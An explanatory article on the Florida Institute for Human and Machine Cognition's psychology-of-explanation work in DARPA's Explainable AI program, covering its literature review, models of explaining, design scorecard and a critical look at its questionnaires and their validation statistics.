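# IHMC's award in DARPA's Explainable AI program: psychological models and measures of explanation

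## What DARPA asked for and who received the award

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems that give people reasons for their outputs. It was also the name of a research program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams in the program built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola, studied the psychology of explanation. It was asked to find out what an explanation has to do for the person who receives it, and how to tell whether it has done so. Over four years, the team reviewed the research on explanation, studied how people explain complicated things, and wrote questionnaires and tests for judging AI systems' explanations.

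### Models that users could not follow

DARPA's solicitation for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems to AI's success. Early systems drew logical inferences over symbols that a person could more or less read, and a trace of those inferences could serve as the basis for an explanation. But these systems were too expensive to build and proved brittle in real conditions. Machine learning systems did better because they construct their own internal representations from data, but as a result users could no longer follow their reasoning. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain.

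David Gunning managed the program at DARPA, and David Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the reasoning traces from early systems had not met users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. This is the best reason for having psychologists in the program. If readable traces had left users unsatisfied, making neural networks readable would not be enough either.

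DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations, many of them false alarms, from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data, and who must decide which to pursue. The other was a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and must decide how to use it on later missions. The analyst mainly wants to know why the algorithm flagged a particular item. Researchers call this a local explanation. The operator needs a global explanation, which describes how the system works in general and where it is strong or weak. DARPA did not use the terms "local" and "global" in 2016, but it wanted both kinds of explanation. It considered explaining single decisions the basic capability and explaining the whole model's strengths and weaknesses more advanced. It ranked enabling the user to find and correct the system's mistakes as the hardest, and conceded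 that most techniques at the time could not do this.

An explanation of any kind affects the user's mental model, which is their understanding of how a system works and where it fails. According to Gunning and Aha, a user with a good mental model can predict what the system will do in a situation new to both. For example, an operator who knows that a drone steers by landmarks can predict that it may have trouble over fresh snow. A good mental model should lead to appropriate trust, which means relying on the system where it is right and doubting or overriding it where it is wrong. Increasing trust is not itself the aim, because an explanation that persuades an analyst to accept a false alarm makes trust less appropriate.

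The program's weakest premise was that a gain in accuracy tends to reduce explainability, and vice versa. Gunning (2017) graphed this trade-off in his briefing slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and marked the explainability axis "notional". The graph reflected informed opinion, since nobody had a scale for comparing how explainable a decision tree and a neural network were. Developing such a scale was part of the psychology team's task.

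### The solicitation of August 2016

DARPA began planning the program in 2015, according to the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). On August 10, 2016, it published a broad agency announcement (DARPA-BAA-16-53), the form in which US agencies invite proposals on an open research problem. It accepted full proposals until November 1. The work was to start in May 2017 and last four years, with eighteen months of technology demonstrations followed by thirty months of comparative evaluations.

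DARPA split the work into two technical areas. In the first, TA1, several teams would each build a complete system, with a learned model that is easier to explain and an interface that delivers the explanation. They could modify deep networks to learn more explainable features, use inherently interpretable model types, or treat any existing model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs. Each team would work on data analysis, autonomous systems, or both. The second area, TA2, covered the psychology of explanation. DARPA reserved the role of evaluator for the government and invited no proposals for it.

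The TA2 team had four tasks. It would summarize current psychological theories of explanation for the engineers and the evaluator, and say which it thought most useful. It would turn those theories into a computational model. It would also advise the TA1 teams on what an effective explanation requires, and the evaluator on how to measure effectiveness. DARPA called measuring effectiveness "a research challenge in its own right".

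The computational model was the most ambitious item. A verbal theory may hold that people prefer explanations that are simple or that mention causes. A computational model has to turn such claims into a procedure that uses facts about an explanation to predict how well it will work. DARPA wanted those predictions checked against the results of the TA1 evaluations. Trials with human users are slow and costly, and a developer with a reliable model could have discarded bad explanations before recruiting anybody. Such a model would also have allowed the psychological theory to be tested publicly each year on systems built by other teams.

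| Due | Date, from a May 2017 start | What the TA2 team owed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 6 | November 2017 | Draft summary of psychological theories of explanation |
| Month 12 | May 2018 | Final written summary |
| Month 24 | May 2019 | Computational model of explanation |
| Each year of Phase 2 | November 2018 to May 2021 | Demonstration that the model predicts how well TA1 explanations perform |
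| End of Phase 2 | May 2021 | Software for the computational model |

DARPA expected the TA1 teams to demonstrate working systems at months 6 and 12 and to enter their first evaluation in months 14 to 16. The final summary of the psychology was due at month 12, so the engineers would have settled much of their first design before they could read it. The draft at month 6 and the duty to give advice along the way helped a little, but the psychology was always more likely to shape how the teams tested their systems than how they built them.

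The milestones also became less demanding. The list Gunning showed in November 2017 still included the two summaries, the model and the software, but not the yearly test of the model's predictions. The schedule Gunning and Aha published in 2019 called for the team to develop a "theoretical model" and then refine it in support of the other teams, without mentioning computation. The team did not deliver the predictive program that DARPA had first described.

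### The team

According to its *Financial Statements*, IHMC became a not-for-profit corporation under a Florida statute in 2004 and had revenue of about $25 million in the year to June 2021, as the XAI program ended. Its partners on the award were Michigan Technological University and MacroCognition, the psychologist Gary Klein's research company.

Robert Hoffman of IHMC was the principal investigator. He is a cognitive psychologist who had spent much of his career studying how experts think and how interviewers can draw out knowledge that experts find hard to put into words. Klein had helped found the field of naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study how experienced people such as fire commanders make decisions at work, under time pressure and with incomplete information. Earlier psychologists had mostly studied choices in the laboratory. Klein had found that experts recognize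 the kind of situation they are in, think of an action that fits, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. They seldom weigh options side by side. According to Gunning's summary, the team planned to extend this theory to explanation and to include this kind of mental simulation in its account of how a user comes to understand a machine.

William Clancey, also at IHMC, had worked at Stanford in the 1970s on MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) for advising doctors on bacterial infections. One of MYCIN's founding papers, by Shortliffe and Buchanan, comes first in the list of early explanation research in DARPA's solicitation. Clancey built a tutoring program on top of MYCIN's rules and found that rules good enough to reach a diagnosis left out much of what a student needed to understand it, such as why a rule held and why the program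 asked its questions in that order. During the award, he returned to this experience in a paper with Hoffman on the lessons of tutoring systems for XAI, which he lists among the team's papers in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

Shane Mueller of Michigan Tech is a cognitive psychologist who builds computer models of thought. His university described his part of the work as naturalistic theories of explanation and "a computational cognitive model of explanatory reasoning". Jordan Litman was IHMC's psychometrician, a specialist in writing questionnaires and checking that they measure what they should.

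Gunning's November 2017 slides also include Peter Pirolli of IHMC, Simon Attfield of Middlesex University in London, and Colonel Timothy Cullen of the US Air Force's school for strategists. When Clancey described the group after the program had ended, he named only Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and himself. Those four wrote most of the work produced under the award.

### The agreement and the money

IHMC's award was a cooperative agreement, although people have called it a contract and a grant. DARPA stated in the solicitation that it would award no grants and would choose among procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and a more flexible form, the "other transaction". The team's reports cite agreement FA8650-17-2-7711 with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The first six characters identify AFRL's office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, as they do in AFRL's *Grant/Cooperative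 Agreement Award*, a model form for such agreements. Under the Defense Department's numbering rules, in eCFR's *Information Reporting on Awards Subject to 31 U.S.C. Chapter 61*, the next two digits are the fiscal year, here 2017, and the 2 that follows means a cooperative agreement. A grant would have a 1 in that position, and other instruments outside procurement would have a 3.

Under a procurement contract, the government buys something for its own use. Grants and cooperative agreements both support work that serves a public purpose, but under a cooperative agreement the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. That arrangement fits a team whose job was to advise the program's other participants.

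There is little public information about the funding. In April 2017, Michigan Tech announced in *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) that Mueller would receive $808,450 over four years. Two years later, the university's *DARPA Research Mentioned in AI Magazine Article* (2019) described the same four-year project as worth $255,000. The first figure is probably the better guide to what DARPA committed, because it is exact and comes from the announcement of the award itself. The gap is too large to be rounding, but the later figure may cover only part of the funding.

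A search found no figure for IHMC's total award. One should exist, because the Defense Department must report all money it obligates under cooperative agreements to a database that feeds USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. If Michigan Tech was paid through IHMC, as team partners usually are, the total was larger than Mueller's $808,450. For comparison, Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, put the contract of one TA1 team, under Charles River Analytics, at close to $8 million over the same four years.

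### Who did what

Eleven TA1 teams built systems. The teams at Charles River Analytics, UC Berkeley and UCLA worked on both problem areas, autonomous systems and data analysis. Oregon State University, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and Carnegie Mellon University worked only on autonomous systems. The other five, at SRI International, Raytheon BBN, the University of Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers, worked only on data analysis. Their approaches had little in common. Rutgers explained a model's decision by choosing the training examples that would best teach it to a person, while PARC built an interactive display for a simulated drone.

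IHMC, which was helping to write the tests, may also have worked on this side of the program. Printed Electronics Now (2017) reported that PARC named IHMC among its partners when it announced its project in July 2017. DARPA's rules allowed an organization to hold awards in both areas if it submitted separate proposals. By November, IHMC was no longer on Gunning's roster for the PARC team, and Gunning and Aha did not list it there in 2019. Any overlap seems to have been short.

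The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. For the first phase, its staff and IHMC drew up a framework that every TA1 team was to use as a template for its own experiments. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions, in which users would do a task with the system's explanations, with only some of them, with none, and with a conventional system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first three separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the system itself, and the fourth shows whether making a model explainable has made it worse than a conventional one. The teams would then measure the results in categories from IHMC's model of how explanation works, including the user's satisfaction, mental model, performance and trust.

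Each team still chose its own first-phase task and ran its own study, so scores could not be compared across teams. DARPA had planned to address this in the second phase with common test problems from the evaluator. IHMC's role was advisory throughout. It could tell the engineers what the psychology implied and give the Navy's evaluators instruments, but under the solicitation, it had no power to make a TA1 team change a design or adopt a measure.

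## How people explain: the literature review, the case study and the models

In 2017 and 2018 Hoffman, Klein and others published four essays called "Explaining Explanation" in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. According to McDonnell's *Explaining Explanation*, the essays covered the theory of explanation, the empirical research, "causal landscapes" and deep neural networks. In the first, Hoffman asked how intelligent systems might explain their workings and how they might make people better at understanding and explaining things. Making people better at understanding requires evidence about people, whereas an engineer can work on a system's explanations without meeting a user. In *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"*, Hoffman, Klein and Mueller (2018) wrote that the team planned to produce conceptual models of explaining, an analysis of cases in which people had explained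 computer systems, computer models of the thinking involved, and measures for evaluation.

### The literature review

The team issued its literature review in February 2018, three months before DARPA's deadline for the final summary, and enlarged it a year later. The enlarged version, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), added nearly 200 references and a section on experiments in which people had evaluated explainable systems. It drew on philosophy, psychology, linguistics and research on teamwork, and on the old expert systems and tutoring programs. The team called the review "necessarily selective" and described its scope without naming databases or search terms. Only the section on experiments had explicit inclusion criteria. A system had to contain or simulate a non-trivial algorithm, its makers had to present some aspect of it as explanatory, and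 people had to have evaluated the explanation.

A selective review can show that an idea has a long history or that somebody has already tried a method, but not how common a result is or how large an effect is on average, because readers do not know what the reviewers left out. For example, most of the experiments that Mueller and colleagues found had fewer than 100 participants, but that may not be true of the field. The review has outside support on one point, that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. Miller (2017) made this judgment in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophy and psychology of explanation. Miller was outside the team at the time but later wrote papers with it.

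The review's main conclusion was that whether something explains depends partly on what the user already knows, what the situation demands and what the user is trying to do. No statement, diagram or heat map (an image on which color marks the regions that most influenced a classifier) is therefore an explanation by itself. A linear model, which adds up weighted factors, is simple to a statistician, but one with hundreds of factors explains little to most people. In conversation, too, listeners expect a speaker to leave out what they already know, so a speaker who explains the obvious may make them think they have missed something. For this reason Mueller and colleagues treated explaining as an interaction in which each side adjusts to the other.

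They also concluded that users explain systems to themselves. In most of the experiments they examined, the system only justified individual decisions, and participants had to work out how it operated in general. There is good evidence from education that such effort helps. Michelene Chi and colleagues found in 1994 that prompting students to explain what they were studying improved their learning. Mueller and colleagues therefore favored tools that let users explore, for example by returning the AI to an earlier state, changing one feature of a case and running it again.

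The evidence that exploring an AI system is enough to understand it was weaker. Mueller and colleagues relied on a 2012 experiment by Todd Kulesza and others, in which people used a music recommender and corrected its reasoning. Participants who received fuller explanations at the start did no better at correcting it, and the reviewers inferred that the most effective participants may have learned by using the system. But Kulesza's team also reported that participants with fuller explanations quickly formed sound mental models, while the others failed to do so in five days of use, which favors instruction. The reviewers doubted that exploring particular cases always gives a user a general understanding, and noted that a user's understanding can go out of date if the system keeps learning after release.

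Mueller and colleagues advised XAI researchers to report experiments as psychologists do, describing the participants, instructions, procedures, tasks, measures and control conditions. In a few of the studies, the opening instructions told participants how the AI worked, which is itself an explanation. Many papers gave no details of their instructions, so readers cannot tell whether the group "without explanations" had in fact received one. Mueller and colleagues also found no experiment that included deliberately poor explanations for comparison. Without that condition, researchers cannot tell whether a benefit comes from the content of an explanation or merely from having something to read.

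### Seventy-three cases of explaining

In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others* (2021), Klein, Hoffman and colleagues studied explaining as an activity, whereas most earlier research had treated an explanation as a set of statements. Their archival study analyzed existing accounts of 73 cases, with particular interest in those where somebody explained a complex system or technology. They derived two models from the 73 cases.

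One model describes local explaining, which begins when a device does something surprising, and the other describes global explaining. Suppose a drone that steers by landmarks drifts off course over fresh snow and its operator asks why. To explain locally, an engineer has to find out what the operator expected, supply the missing fact (the snow hid the landmarks) and check whether the answer satisfies the operator. A global explanation could come before the first flight, when nothing surprising has happened. The engineer would then have to judge how much the operator knows about navigation, describe how the drone matches what it sees to a stored map, and check that the operator understands.

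In practice people mix the two. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues reported in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) that global explanations in the corpus often contained particular instances, and local ones often contained a generalization. The engineer who mentions snow will probably add that the drone has trouble wherever landmarks are hard to see. A system that can only justify single decisions leaves the user to make that generalization.

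Klein and colleagues held that explaining includes considering what the learner knows and finding out whether the learner is satisfied. People often fall short of this sensible standard. Schaffer, Terfloth and Schulte (2024) studied people explaining a technological artifact and asked them what they thought their listeners knew. The explainers' assumptions were vague at first and grew firmer, but explainers often stopped even though they believed the listener still had gaps. An AI system that imitated ordinary human explainers would do the same.

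The archival study can show what people do when they explain, and its 73 cases are enough to reveal variety. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show that a particular step by the explainer helped listeners learn more.

Klein and colleagues also concluded that the cases exposed mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what sort of explanation encourages learning. The team's other papers reject several beliefs of this kind:

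- An explanation is a thing that an algorithm can produce and deliver, whoever receives it.
- The user takes in what the system delivers, and understanding follows. The team calls this "spoon feeding".
- Users always want an explanation. In fact the need usually arises from a surprise or an unmet goal.
- One explanation settles the matter, even if the system later changes.
- A user who can see a system's workings will understand them.

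According to *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* (Hoffman, Miller and Clancey, 2022), much XAI research still rests on the spoon-feeding model. DARPA's early diagram of the explanation process, which the team helped develop, also rested on it.

### Explanation as abduction

The team turned to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for a theory of what users do when they explain a system to themselves. Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. Later philosophers stated this reasoning more formally, in a form often called inference to the best explanation. In John and Susan Josephson's version, if a hypothesis H would explain a set of observations D, and no other hypothesis explains D as well, then H is probably true.

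Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, thought this too static. They assembled Peirce's scattered remarks into a process with five parts:

1. Somebody observes an event that is surprising or interesting and not trivial.
2. They generate one or more possible explanations from what they already know.
3. They judge how plausible each is, with or without estimating probabilities.
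4. They usually settle on one.
5. They hold it tentatively and look for further cases that might overturn it.

An operator who sees the drone drift may suspect wind, a faulty compass or the snow. Calm weather makes wind implausible, and the compass passes a check. The operator settles on the snow and tests that explanation on the next flight over a frozen lake. This test is the important step for XAI, because an operator can run it only if the system allows experiments.

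The account uses the term "abduction" somewhat more broadly than Peirce did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* describes abduction as the step that produces new hypotheses. Deduction then derives testable consequences, and induction evaluates the hypotheses. Hoffman and colleagues called the whole sequence abduction, though they acknowledged that Peirce sometimes treated abductive reasoning as a hybrid that involves the other two. This choice of term has little effect on their advice to designers.

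They found the same pattern in Klein's earlier research. In his data/frame model, people fit what they observe into a frame, a provisional account of the situation, and the frame affects what they count as relevant data. This process is a loop, whereas Peirce's reads more like a sequence with a beginning and an end. The team's own "Plausibility Cycle", a 2019 model of self-explanation, starts with a surprise that prompts the user to build a story. The user notices gaps where the story is implausible, tries to fill them, and tests the result.

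But a plausible story can be false. In later work on plausibility judgments, Klein (2023) cited the organizational theorist Karl Weick's view that plausibility drives how people make sense of events more than accuracy does. This is a serious problem for any design that relies on users to explain things to themselves. If the compass was faulty and the check missed it, the operator now has a satisfying explanation and will mistakenly trust the drone in clear weather. Exploration helps only if the user comes across cases that would expose the mistake.

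Hoffman and colleagues wrote that their analysis explains why some XAI projects succeed more than others. Most systems, they said, offer only local explanations and do not help users find out where the AI works badly. They did not compare the results of any projects, so this claim is better read as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving one group of users tools for exploration and another group only the local explanations.

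### From theory to design advice

The team turned these ideas into fourteen principles for designers in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021). They objected that developers often build an algorithm around an untested assumption, such as that explanations should be simple, and never check whether it helps anyone. They advised developers to start from the user's work, decide what an explanation is meant to improve, and only then choose how to measure it. They also recommended combining methods, such as giving examples to establish what the system normally does and then contrasting two similar cases to show what makes the difference.

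Some of the principles are better supported than others. Contrast has a clear rationale, since scientists isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time. For self-explanation, the 2023 paper by Hoffman and colleagues cites Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina's experiment on nutrition decisions. People who saw the AI's explanation but not its recommendation made better decisions and learned more than people who saw only the recommendation or both. Having to reach the conclusion themselves seems to have made them think. The experiment is also evidence against assuming that users will study an explanation just because a system displays it, a warning that the 2023 paper includes among its twelve principles.

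The most practical product was the Self-Explanation Scorecard, which Klein, Hoffman and Mueller first described in 2019. Its eight levels rank what a system gives users to work with. The right-hand column below applies each level to the drone.

| Level | What the system offers | What the drone's operator might get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Null | Nothing | Only the drone's movements |
| 2. Features | Some of what the AI analyzed | Camera images with the landmarks outlined |
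| 3. Successes | Cases that went well | Recordings of flights that stayed on course |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the AI works | A note that it matches landmarks to a stored map |
| 5. AI reasoning | The rules or weights behind a choice | Scores for each position the drone considered |
| 6. Failures | Cases that went wrong | Recordings of flights that went astray |
| 7. Comparisons | Contrasts between cases | The same route with and without snow |
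| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for the failures, or the means to find them | A simulator in which the operator can add snow |

A developer can use the scorecard before recruiting any participants, and many would find that their heat maps put their systems on level 2. According to Mueller and colleagues, such surface features do little by themselves to show how an AI works. The scorecard ranks kinds of information by how complex the user's reasoning can become with their help. The ranking is ordinal, so the distance between levels has no meaning. The team supposed that higher levels generally give users more relevant material, but did not claim that a higher level always works better. Mueller and colleagues reported that they had found the scorecard useful for helping developers see strengths and weaknesses in their designs. A trial showing that users of level 7 systems understand them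 better than users of level 4 systems understand theirs would be stronger support.

### The computational model

DARPA had wanted a program that could predict how well an explanation would work. In November 2020, Mueller told a conference of mathematical psychologists that the team had put its theory into mathematical and computational form (Mueller, 2020, *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). The model of the user's learning had two levels, which Mueller matched to the popular division of thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a deliberate System 2.

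On the intuitive level, feedback gradually tunes a mental model. Mueller connected this with research by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in whose 1988 model a learner attaches a weight to each cue and corrects it after every outcome:

change in weight = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

Suppose snow is the only cue, the operator starts with a weight of 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and the drone goes astray (an outcome of 1) on every snowy flight. The operator's expectation of trouble rises to 0.2 after one flight, 0.36 after two and about 0.59 after four. An operator who learns this way needs to see many failures and learns nothing about fog from them.

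The deliberate level covers building a mental model, rearranging it and testing hypotheses. For this level, Mueller drew on the theory of knowledge spaces, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985. The theory represents what a person knows as the set of problems they can solve. Only certain sets are possible, because some problems depend on others. One sentence, "it steers by landmarks", could move the operator at once to a state in which snow, fog and open water all look risky. On this theory, explanations are useful because they can replace a long run of trial and error. Mueller and colleagues included the same idea, stated in words, in their 2021 design principles.

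A year after Mueller's talk, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that developing computational models had "proved to be a bridge too far". They credited the team with descriptive models instead, and considered these critical to the program's evaluation methods. The two accounts are compatible because Mueller had presented a model of how users learn but reported no tests of it, including the test against TA1 results that DARPA had wanted. A search found no test published since.

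A descriptive model names the parts of a process and the order in which they tend to occur. An evaluator can use it to decide what to look for, such as whether a user was surprised or noticed a gap. A predictive model would have to forecast, before a trial of two explanations of the same drone, which group of operators will better anticipate the next failure, and preferably by how much. If operators who watch failed flights do better, the Plausibility Cycle can account for it because the failures exposed gaps and the operators filled them, but it can also account for worse performance because the gaps stayed open. Since the model fits both results, a developer cannot use it to choose between the explanations.

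To make such forecasts with Mueller's approach, someone would have had to work out, for each TA1 system, what a user could know about it and how each explanation would change that knowledge. The systems differed so widely that much of the work would have been new each time. The abduction paper had also described a computational obstacle. Tom Bylander and colleagues proved in 1991 that finding a best explanation that is plausible, complete and has no unnecessary parts is, in general, NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. People avoid that search by accepting a plausible explanation, but a program that predicts people must then predict which one they will accept.

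Computational models of explaining are feasible in narrower settings. Tenenbaum and coauthors built one in which an explainer considers the questioner's current beliefs and chooses the explanation that will be most useful to them afterward. In tests on questions about plans, it reproduced human explanations in a wide variety of scenarios. The model predicts what a person will say, but DARPA wanted to know how much the listener would gain from hearing it.

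## The questionnaires and tests, and how well they were validated

The Navy's evaluators needed instruments that eleven very different teams could use. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed six kinds: ratings of explanations by independent judges, ratings by users, and measures of mental models, curiosity, trust and performance. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), changed the instruments little but omitted the figures that the team had offered as evidence for its satisfaction scale.

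### The assumed chain

Both versions start from a diagram that puts the measures in order. In it, instruction gives a user a first mental model of the task and the AI. The user then works with the system, receives explanations and refines that model. A better mental model leads to appropriate trust and reliance, and to better performance. If this is right, good and satisfying explanations should eventually improve performance.

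This chain is a hypothesis, and any link in it could fail. An operator may be satisfied with a false explanation of why the drone drifted. People can also perform well without understanding much. Hoffman and colleagues cited experiments by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in which people successfully controlled a simulated industrial process with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. Yet the "primary hypothesis" in *Metrics for Explainable AI* was that a measure of performance is also a measure of the user's mental model. By 2023 the team described this as an assumption that researchers should test, and called the diagram "deficient" as a psychological model. The diagram is still useful as a list of things to measure, but a developer who has measured only satisfaction cannot use it to infer that users will perform better.

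### Ratings of explanations

The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items. A judge decides whether an explanation helps the user understand the system, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, and shows how to use the system, how accurate the system is and how much to trust it. The judges should be researchers or domain experts who did not build the system, and they judge the explanation separately from any use of the system.

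The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for users who have worked with the system. It covers the same seven points and adds an eighth, whether the explanation is useful to the user's goals. Users rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), so totals run from 8 to 40. The two instruments can give different results. For example, a note that the drone matches landmarks to a stored map may be clear and correct but still not help an operator decide whether to fly this morning.

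The checklist depends on context more than the team intended. Its first item is that the explanation "helps me understand" the system, and a judge who knows navigation will agree with this about explanations that would baffle a new operator. The team's own view that whether something is an explanation depends on who receives it implies the same difficulty.

### Mental models and curiosity

For mental models, the team offered a menu of eleven methods. These six show the range:

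| Method | What the user does | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking aloud | Reports thoughts while working | Transcripts take a long time to analyze |
| Prediction | Says what the AI will do in a new case, and why | Researchers must justify their choice of cases and code the free answers |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts and the links between them | Drawing takes time |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | The results show little about processes |
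| Glitch detection | Looks for errors in an explanation | Somebody has to plant the errors |
| ShadowBox Lite | Lists what is right and wrong in an explanation, then sees an expert's list | The lists may not cover the whole mental model |

Hoffman and colleagues advised using more than one method, because different methods may give conflicting results. They cited a study by Olivier St-Cyr and Catherine Burns in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions.

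Most of these methods produce sentences, which researchers can break into propositions and compare with an expert's. The team's example is a car's cruise control. The expert's account contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user's completeness score is then:

completeness = expert's propositions that the user also states ÷ all the expert's propositions

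A user who states three of the six points scores 50%, even if they add that cruise control brakes the car on steep hills, which is false of the device the team described. The formula also gives the position of a magnet as much weight as the driver's ability to disengage the system. Hoffman and colleagues wanted evaluators to consider correctness, coherence and usefulness as well, but gave no formula for them.

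To save effort, the IHMC team suggested testing the mental models of only 10 to 12 participants. If the results agreed with performance, later studies could measure performance alone. This is risky because with 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and even then its true size is very uncertain.

The Curiosity Checklist is for users who have just asked for an explanation. They tick any of six reasons for asking, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next, why it did not decide otherwise, or what they missed when it surprised them. Existing curiosity questionnaires, including one by Litman, treat curiosity as a personality trait, but a developer needs to know what prompted a particular question. The team also proposed using the number of ticks to measure the depth of a user's curiosity, but an operator with a single urgent question may be more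 curious than one who ticks four boxes. The checklist misses users who never ask, which matters because the team warned that explanations can suppress curiosity, for example by overwhelming people with detail.

### Trust and the work system

The trust scale has eight statements with the same five response options. Users rate whether the system works well, is predictable, is reliable, is safe to rely on, is quick and outperforms a novice, and whether they like using it and are wary of it. Most of the statements come from a questionnaire that Béatrice Cahour and Jean-François Forzy used in research on cruise control.

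Hoffman and colleagues recommended giving the scale, or a few statements from it, repeatedly during a study. Trust can collapse when a neural network makes an error no person would make, and recover as the user sees more explanations and more cases. A single score at the end would not show these changes. However, frequent questionnaires burden the participants, as the team acknowledged in 2023.

A high trust score is not necessarily a good result. One of the statements users rate is that they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time", which is true of hardly any real system. To judge whether trust is appropriate, a researcher has to compare the ratings with how well the system did on the cases the user saw.

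The last kind of measure concerns the work system, meaning the person and the AI together. Researchers can record success and speed on the task, how well the user predicts the AI's outputs, and how easily the user can correct it. Hoffman and colleagues saw particular promise in setting a pass mark and counting how many cases users need before they reach it. In principle this would make different XAI systems comparable, though only if the pass marks were equally hard to reach. The team thought the most powerful test might be whether prospective users adopt the system at all. Adoption is a doubtful measure of explanations since, as the team noted, shallow ones may be enough to persuade many people to adopt a system.

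### The evidence for the satisfaction scale

The satisfaction scale was the only one of these instruments for which the team published validation figures. It first tested content validity, which is whether the statements cover what they should. At a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people, among them fifteen computer scientists and three psychologists, judged a draft with nine statements. They marked each as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The team summarized the votes with the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975:

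content validity ratio = (favorable votes − half the raters) ÷ half the raters

The ratio is +1 if every vote is favorable, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. It averaged 0.43 (about 72% favorable) for people with doctorates and for those who called themselves researchers, 0.57 for "others", and 0.60 (80% favorable) for computer scientists.

Lawshe counted only "essential" votes as favorable, but Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" votes too. Suppose 20 of the 35 raters call a statement essential, 8 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's method gives a ratio of 0.14, and the team's gives 0.60. Random answers would average 0.33 by the team's method, because two of the three options count as favorable, so 0.43 is weak support. It is also below the threshold of 0.50 that the team cited. Hoffman and colleagues still considered the agreement reasonably high, given the number of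 raters. They did not report the "essential" votes separately, so nobody can recalculate the ratios by Lawshe's method.

The team dropped one statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. The eight remaining statements are all favorable to the explanation, so a participant who tends to agree with any statement will appear satisfied.

Next, the team calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the different statements in a scale. Its usual maximum is 1, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.7. The result was 0.86, which is good, but it does not fit the average correlation of 0.71 that the team reported between pairs of statements. If the answers to each statement are about equally spread out, then for k statements with an average correlation of r:

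alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the eight statements had an average correlation of 0.71 with one another, alpha would be about 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 requires an average of only about 0.43. The team may have mislabeled the 0.71, because under the same assumption an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of 0.71 between each statement and the total score. The team did not report whose answers it used. If they were the votes from the DARPA meeting, alpha describes opinions about the questionnaire, not users' satisfaction.

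The last test was whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The team wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at IHMC, rated the explanations. The good ones received a mean score of 42.75 (standard deviation 3.40), and the bad ones 30.00 (standard deviation 11.46).

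Cohen's d expresses such a difference in units of the typical spread of the ratings. Here it was 1.5, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this big if the two kinds of explanation receive the same ratings on average. The team reported it as below 0.08, which misses the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The F statistic, from which the p value comes, compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* gives F as .455, almost certainly with the decimal point in the wrong place. An F of .455 would mean a p value of about 0.5. The means and standard deviations give an F of 4.55 if four volunteers rated good explanations and four rated bad ones, and that fits the reported p value.

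The mean of 42.75 is a more serious problem, because the published scale has a maximum of 40. Nine statements would allow 45, so the volunteers probably used the draft that still contained the confusing statement, although the team described the scale in this test as the product of the first one. If so, the volunteers' test did not cover the published version.

Even without these discrepancies, eight people are too few to estimate the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 27 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. Hoffman and colleagues concluded from the two analyses that the scale is valid. The analyses support a weaker claim, that most XAI researchers at one meeting thought the statements relevant and that the scale may distinguish explanations of very different quality.

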